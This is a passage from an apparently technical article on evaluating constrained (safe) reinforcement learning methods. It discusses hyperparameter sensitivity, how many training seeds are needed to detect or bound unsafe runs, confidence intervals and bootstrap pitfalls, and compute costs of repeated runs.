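The PID update had a lower standard deviation of cost than the plain one in only six settings. This is weak evidence against PID, because Spoor and colleagues tested a single configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. A cost 100 units over the limit would add only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term, too little to damp much. Stooke and colleagues used $K_P$ values of 0.25 and 1, although the two implementations' coefficients may not be directly comparable.

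Some of the winners have unsafe seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the PID update wins with an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3. At least one of its ten runs must have exceeded the limit, by the earlier formula for $n$ runs. Spoor and colleagues suggest that users might train with a stricter limit than they need, which would make the training limit another setting to tune.

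### Sensitivity to tuning

Several papers attribute the problem to both the settings and the update rule. OmniSafe's case study attributes PPO-Lagrangian's oscillations to the difficulty of choosing initial values and learning rates. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame parameter sensitivity and the lag in the update, and say that PID methods also have both problems.

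A method's sensitivity to its settings is a property of the method. *CSPO* (2026) presents an algorithm that depends less on the multiplier because it corrects the policy directly when it violates the constraint. Changing the multiplier's learning rate mainly affected the algorithm's behavior before it reached its final result, whereas PPO-Lagrangian had larger cost oscillations and was harder to tune. If two methods have equally mild worst outcomes across seeds at their best settings, the one whose worst outcomes stay mild at other settings is the better choice for a user who cannot search for the best settings.

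Changing the scale of the rewards can make a previously good setting wrong. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the multiplier on the cost must also be ten times larger to have the same effect, so the old step size is effectively ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Their learning curves then stayed nearly identical when they scaled rewards up or down by a factor of ten. Without such a correction, settings that work on one task may fail on another.

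### One setting that reorders the methods

Tomilin and colleagues took most of their training settings from software tuned for robots that run without safety constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds each. One of these settings was PPO's clip, which limits how much a single round of training can change the probability of an action. The table shows average returns on the easiest level of Point Push.

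| Settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | does not use it |
| Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS has the highest return with the original settings. Lowering the clip puts all three PPO-based methods above FOCOPS in return, while their average costs stay between 24.9 and 25.9. PPO-Lagrangian would then rank first under the benchmark's rule, because the other two PPO-based methods are slightly over the cost budget of 25.

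FOCOPS has a coefficient with a similar purpose in place of a clip, and tuning that coefficient raised FOCOPS's return from 52.8 to 71.2 in longer runs. The new ranking therefore holds when both methods are tuned, but the gap shrinks from about 31 points to 10.

The entropy coefficient, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, helps the three PPO-based methods and hurts FOCOPS. Any value shared by all the methods will therefore suit some better than others.

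Average cost was much less sensitive to tuning than return was. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the budget on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration. P3O was less reliable, and its average cost reached 49.8 on a robot-arm task. A tenfold increase in PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate hardly changed its average cost on the two navigation tasks. These runs had at least 300 times as many steps as the driving runs, which may have given the multiplier time to settle.

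The sweep shows that tuning can change how methods rank by average return. It gives only averages over three seeds, so it doesn't show whether a lower clip improved every run or only a few that would otherwise have failed. If it was only a few, much of the low tail of returns came from the clip setting.

### A fair comparison

Researchers comparing methods by their worst outcomes across seeds should use the same task, cost limit, number of training steps and final test for each method. They should try the same number of configurations for each method, over ranges that suit that method. They should also repeat the comparison at more than one cost limit, since the best update rule often changes with the limit.

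The baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method. On the race track, Tetteh and Fleming's version with the bonus had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. PPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 2.5% with closely matched settings and 18.3% with a different initial multiplier and number of updates. The bonus looks harmful against the first baseline and helpful against the second, and an author could have published either comparison. Neither is reliable, because the groups had only two to five runs each.

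Researchers should choose settings by the measure they intend to report, because the settings with the best average return may do worse than others on their worst seeds. They then need new seeds for the final result, just as a policy chosen for its test results needs new test episodes.

The worst results across seeds at default settings are still worth reporting for users who won't tune the method. Comparing them with the worst results after tuning gives an estimate of how much of the problem better settings can remove. Training the worst runs for longer would test the other common explanation, that the training budget was too short.

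## Whether a tail can be estimated from the seeds researchers can afford

To compare two methods by their worst runs, before or after tuning, a researcher needs a sample that includes some bad runs. Most of the studies above used three to five seeds per method, which may be too few to produce a bad run.

### The chance of training a bad run

Suppose that the worst 10% of a method's runs are the ones that matter. Each new run has a 90% chance of falling outside that tenth, so the chance that $n$ runs include at least one from it is $1 - 0.9^n$. For the worst share $q$, the number of runs that makes this chance at least 95% is

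$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)},$$

or roughly $3/q$ when $q$ is small.

| Runs | Chance of including one of the worst 10% | Chance of including one of the worst 5% | Upper limit on the unsafe share if no run is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 14% |
| 29 | 95% | 77% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

An experiment with three seeds will miss the worst tenth of outcomes almost three times out of four. Researchers need 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one outcome from the worst tenth, and 59 for the worst twentieth.

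Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. On the pendulum task where Tanaka and Mahmood saw about 30% of PPO runs fail, a researcher would see no failures 34% of the time with three seeds, and only 3% of the time with ten. For the network defender that failed in one run out of 25, a researcher would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure if its true failure rate is 4%.

If $n+1$ runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the next run has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being worse than all $n$ before it (ignoring ties). That chance is 25% after three seeds, 17% after five and 9% after ten. If ten readers each train one run of a method published with three seeds, the chance that at least one of them gets a worse policy than any in the paper is 10/13, or 77%.

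### When every run is safe

The last column of the table covers the case where a researcher finds no unsafe run. As with test episodes that show no violations, the 95% upper limit is the unsafe share $p$ at which the chance of $n$ safe runs, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all three runs are safe, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an unsafe run is 63%, so the result does not rule out a method that usually produces unsafe policies.

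Pooling runs across tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on the unsafe share averaged over those tasks. Chemingui and colleagues trained O3SRL from three seeds on each of eight tasks, and their figures imply that exactly one of the 24 runs exceeded the budget. This gives an upper limit of about 18% on the average unsafe share. The failure occurred on DroneRun, where one failure in three runs is compatible with an unsafe share as high as 86%.

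### Why small samples understate the tail

It takes more runs to measure how bad the tail is than to see one bad run. Suppose each run of a method has a mean cost of 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The method's true CVaR across runs at level 0.1 is 100. With ten runs, the estimate is the cost of the worst run, which is 100 if the sample includes a bad run and 10 if it does not, so the average estimate is 69. With five runs the average is 47, and with three it is 34. Even with 100 runs it is 89, because fewer than ten bad runs in the sample lower the estimate, while more than ten cannot raise it above 100.

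A bootstrap does not correct this, because it resamples the observed runs and can never produce one worse than the worst of them. Suppose a researcher had trained only the first eight runs of the invented method B, which all have costs between 10 and 12. The bootstrap interval for the unsafe share would be 0% to 0%, although the unsafe share in the full set of ten runs is 20%. The formula above gives an upper limit of 31% for eight safe runs.

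To estimate costs beyond the worst one observed, a researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution. A normal curve fitted to those eight costs gives a CVaR of about 12.8 at level 0.1, but the CVaR of the full set of ten runs is 90. The assumption fails because B's runs fall into separate groups, which the researcher could not have seen from the first eight costs.

The same weakness affects a published interval. On the easiest MetaDrive level, Tetteh and Fleming trained three policies with PPO-Lagrangian and three with the CLIP bonus. The catastrophe rates were 10%, 12% and 20% with PPO-Lagrangian, and 20%, 28% and 50% with the bonus. Their bootstrap interval for the increase, 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points, makes the evidence of harm look stronger than it is. No resample of these six runs could have favoured the bonus, because the best run with it only equals the worst run without it.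 A permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.2.

Estimating percentiles also takes many runs. With five runs, the usual interpolation places the 5th percentile between the worst and second-worst runs, regardless of the method's true 5th percentile. Even with 100 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the 5th percentile stretches from the lowest score to the tenth lowest if no shape is assumed for the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the accuracy of their percentile range depends on the number of runs, which makes it less suitable when each run requires a lot of resources. They argue that even with five runs it reflects the observed spread better than a standard deviation does. This is a reasonable argument for using it to describe those five runs, but it doesn't show that they predict future runs well.

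### Unequal numbers of seeds

Requiring a method to be safe on every seed puts careful researchers at a disadvantage, because a method is more likely to fail when they train more seeds. If each run has an 80% chance of being safe, the method passes 51% of the time with three seeds, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

The rule is especially unfair when methods in the same table have different numbers of seeds. Suppose one method has three seeds and another has five, and each seed has an 80% chance of passing. Only the three-seed method will pass 34% of the time, and only the five-seed method will pass 16% of the time.

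In Tetteh and Fleming's comparison on Walker2d, SAC-Lagrangian passed with three safe seeds out of three, and OQ-SAC failed with four out of five. But the 95% intervals for the share of safe runs are practically the same, at 29% to 100% for SAC-Lagrangian and 28% to 99% for OQ-SAC. If the two methods were equally reliable, a single failure among the eight runs would fall on OQ-SAC 62.5% of the time, because it had five of the runs.

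Their first navigation experiment also has unequal numbers of runs: four of PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, two of TRPO-Lagrangian on PointButton1 and one of SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2. This biases any comparison of worst runs, though not the averages, and a single run cannot show variation between seeds. Reporting the number of safe runs out of the total, with an interval, avoids penalising a method for having more seeds.

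### Telling two methods apart

Comparing two tails takes more runs than detecting one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of unsafe runs for two methods. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For unsafe shares of 10% and 30%, this gives about 60 runs per method. An exact test, which is more reliable with counts this small, needs roughly 70. With ten runs per method, an exact test would detect the difference only about 6% of the time, so failing to find a significant difference would be very little evidence that the methods are equally safe.

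The number of runs needed depends strongly on the gap between the two shares. By the same formula, distinguishing a share of 10% from one of 50% takes about 17 runs per method, while distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430.

Comparing averages can take far fewer runs than estimating a tail. Given how much the runs varied on the hardest MetaDrive level, about 14 runs per method would give 80% power to detect a true difference as large as the CLIP bonus's 12.2-point reduction in catastrophes. Tetteh and Fleming had ten, which is close. Three would have been far too few, and three were also too few to confirm the reversal on PointGoal2.

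The results for individual seeds show how misleading a smaller study could have been. Both groups used the same ten seed numbers, so a study with three seeds could have used any of 120 combinations. Depending on the combination, the bonus would have appeared to lower the catastrophe rate by as much as 30 points or raise it by nearly 7. Twelve of the 120 combinations show an increase, and three show no change.

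They also tried two other sets of driving descriptions for CLIP. On the first three seeds, the three sets lowered the catastrophe rate by 18.7, 5.3 and 7.3 points, so the wording seemed to matter. On all ten seeds, the reductions were 12.2, 9.4 and 11.2 points, and most of the difference had disappeared.

### Why more episodes do not replace more runs

Testing a policy is cheaper than training one, so a researcher with few runs may try to make up for it with many test episodes. This works only for the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true catastrophe rate between policies, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of a single episode's outcome for a given policy. With $n$ runs and $m$ episodes per run, the variance of the average is

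$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

More episodes reduce only the second term.

On the hardest MetaDrive level, the ten PPO-Lagrangian policies had catastrophe rates from 14% to 60%. If all ten had been equally dangerous, chance in 50 test episodes would have given their rates a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. The actual figure was 12.9, which implies real differences between policies of about 11 points. These values give the following standard errors for the average rate:

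| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Twenty runs with 25 episodes each give a more precise average than ten runs with 5,000 each. (The calculation assumes new test scenarios for every run, whereas in the study every policy drove the same 50.)

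Calculating an interval as if every episode were independent leaves out the first term. For the 12.2-point reduction, with 500 episodes per method, this gives an interval from 6.9 to 17.5 points. Tetteh and Fleming's run-level interval, from 3.2 to 21.8 points, is about 1.75 times as wide.

The gap can be far larger. In the earlier example of ten policies tested for 100 episodes each, one policy always failed and the other nine never did. The episode-level interval for the 10% failure rate goes from about 8% to 12%, while the run-level interval, which counts one failure in ten runs, goes from 0.3% to 45%. Someone about to train another policy needs the run-level interval, because the episode-level one is only right for using these same ten policies in equal shares.

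Running more episodes still helps to judge the policies already trained. The OQ-SAC policy that failed on Walker2d had a CVaR of 28.3 over ten episodes, and more episodes could establish whether its true CVaR is above 25.

Short tests can also make the seed tail look worse than it is. If all ten PPO-Lagrangian policies on MetaDrive had the same true catastrophe rate of 31.6%, the highest of ten rates measured over 50 episodes would still average about 42%. The highest measured rate was 60%, so that policy probably was worse than the rest, but its true rate is likely somewhat lower. Estimating the seed tail therefore requires many runs, with enough episodes in each to distinguish a bad seed from testing noise.

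### Twenty seeds per method on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra seeds narrow the 95% confidence interval for the mean final score. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, a total of 1,280 runs. For each number of seeds, they computed the interval's half-width as a percentage of the mean and averaged it over the methods and over reward and cost. The average across tasks was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

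Tomilin and colleagues concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and used ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, which they attributed to occasional runs that fail to learn anything useful. If the spread had stayed the same, doubling the seeds would have reduced the half-width to about 21%. The lack of improvement suggests that the first ten runs under-represented these failures.

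On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 showed that those results were not typical. This is likely to happen whenever runs form a large good group and a small bad one. The first three runs may all come from the good group, in which case the interval reflects only the small differences among successful runs, and a reader cannot detect the problem from the interval alone.

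These figures all concern the average, so the advice that five seeds are nearly enough does not apply to the tail. Going from five seeds to 20 raises the chance of including a run from the worst tenth from 41% to 88%. If every run is safe, the upper limit on the true share of unsafe runs also falls from 45% to 14%. Tomilin and colleagues could calculate such limits for each of their methods without new training, by counting how many of its 20 runs on each task exceeded the budget.

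### One method trained twice

Repeating an experiment is the best way to check whether its result would hold up with new seeds. Tetteh and Fleming did this by accident. They trained a second set of MetaDrive policies to test a different calibration of the CLIP bonus, but the software did not apply the new calibration, so both sets had effectively the same configuration.

| Level | First set | Second set | Difference (points) | Permutation p-value |
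|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | −7.5 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | −6.8 | 0.43 |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | +8.2 | 0.29 |

Catastrophe rates for two sets of runs of the same method differed by 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points, while the claimed benefit of the bonus on the hardest level was 12.2 points.

The comparison makes the claim look slightly weaker than it is, because the second set had only five runs, while the main result rests on ten per method. Catastrophe rates on the hardest level had a standard deviation of about 13 points across runs, so a set of ten runs and a set of five would typically differ by about 7 points by chance. A difference of 8.2 is therefore unremarkable. The standard error of the 12.2-point effect is smaller, at about 5 points.

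Even so, the second set weakens the claim. Its rate is only 4 points below the PPO-Lagrangian rate of 31.6%. Across all 15 runs with the bonus, the reduction is about 9.5 points, with an approximate 95% interval from a 21-point reduction to a 2-point increase. The bonus may still help on this level, but the interval now includes zero.

The tail was also worse in the repetition. On the hardest level, 40% of the worst policy's episodes were catastrophic in the first set and 48% in the second. On the middle level, the figure rose from 40% to 44%. A reader who saw only the first set would have underestimated how bad the worst run could be on both levels.

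A second repetition shows how unstable a verdict can be when it requires every seed to stay within the budget. On the race track, Tetteh and Fleming trained one version of their method twice with the same configuration and five seed numbers. Averaged over the last ten epochs of training, the cost was within the budget on four seeds in the first set and all five in the second, so the method failed the first time and passed the second. In the final epoch alone, four seeds were within the budget in the first set and three in the second, so it failed both times. Seed 456 had an average cost of 32.6 in the first set and 12.1 in the second, so reusing a seed number did not reproduce the run.

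### The cost of enough runs

On the hardest MetaDrive level, Tetteh and Fleming's PPO-Lagrangian runs took an average of 4.7 hours each on one graphics processor (GPU), and runs with the bonus took 5.8 hours. At those rates, 29 runs of PPO-Lagrangian would take under six days on one GPU, and 60 runs of each method would take about 26 days. A race-track run took around 19 hours, so 29 of those would take more than three weeks.

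These are large numbers for one comparison, but the whole study used 4,222 GPU-hours, spread over many methods, tasks and settings. The same computing time would have been enough for about 400 runs of each method on the hardest MetaDrive level. The number of seeds a researcher can run therefore depends partly on how many methods and tasks the paper covers. Researchers can use a broad study with three seeds per setting to find which settings deserve attention, and can measure a tail in a narrow study with 60 seeds.

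Faster simulators make it easier to run more seeds. CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on a GPU, with thousands of copies of the environment in parallel. On three tasks that CRAX shares with Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of about 340,000 to a million steps per second for CRAX and 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on a single H100, a high-end GPU, and they estimate that equivalent experiments on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

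That estimate may be too low, because eight methods, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds make 1,920 runs of 500 million steps each, which would take about 18 months at 20,000 steps per second. But researchers who use Safety-Gymnasium usually train for far fewer steps, and Tomilin and colleagues made their navigation tasks harder because CRAX could handle longer training. CRAX therefore saves less time per run than the difference in speed would imply.

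The two weeks covered ten seeds per setting, so 29 seeds would take about six weeks and 60 about twelve. A single comparison is much quicker. A run of plain PPO on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes, so 29 runs would take a little over six hours, and 60 runs of each of two methods about 26 hours. SAC took 41 minutes per run, so the same comparison between two SAC-based methods would take more than three days. These savings are available only for tasks that the fast simulator supports. It currently doesn't support some kinds of collision between rigid bodies, and it doesn't shorten training for robots that learn in the real world.

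A researcher can also save runs by deciding the test in advance. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of a method's runs are unsafe, the researcher needs 29 safe runs in a row and stops at the first unsafe one. A method with 30% unsafe runs is rejected after about three runs on average. However, even a method with 1% unsafe runs fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing one unsafe run makes this less likely but requires 46 runs.
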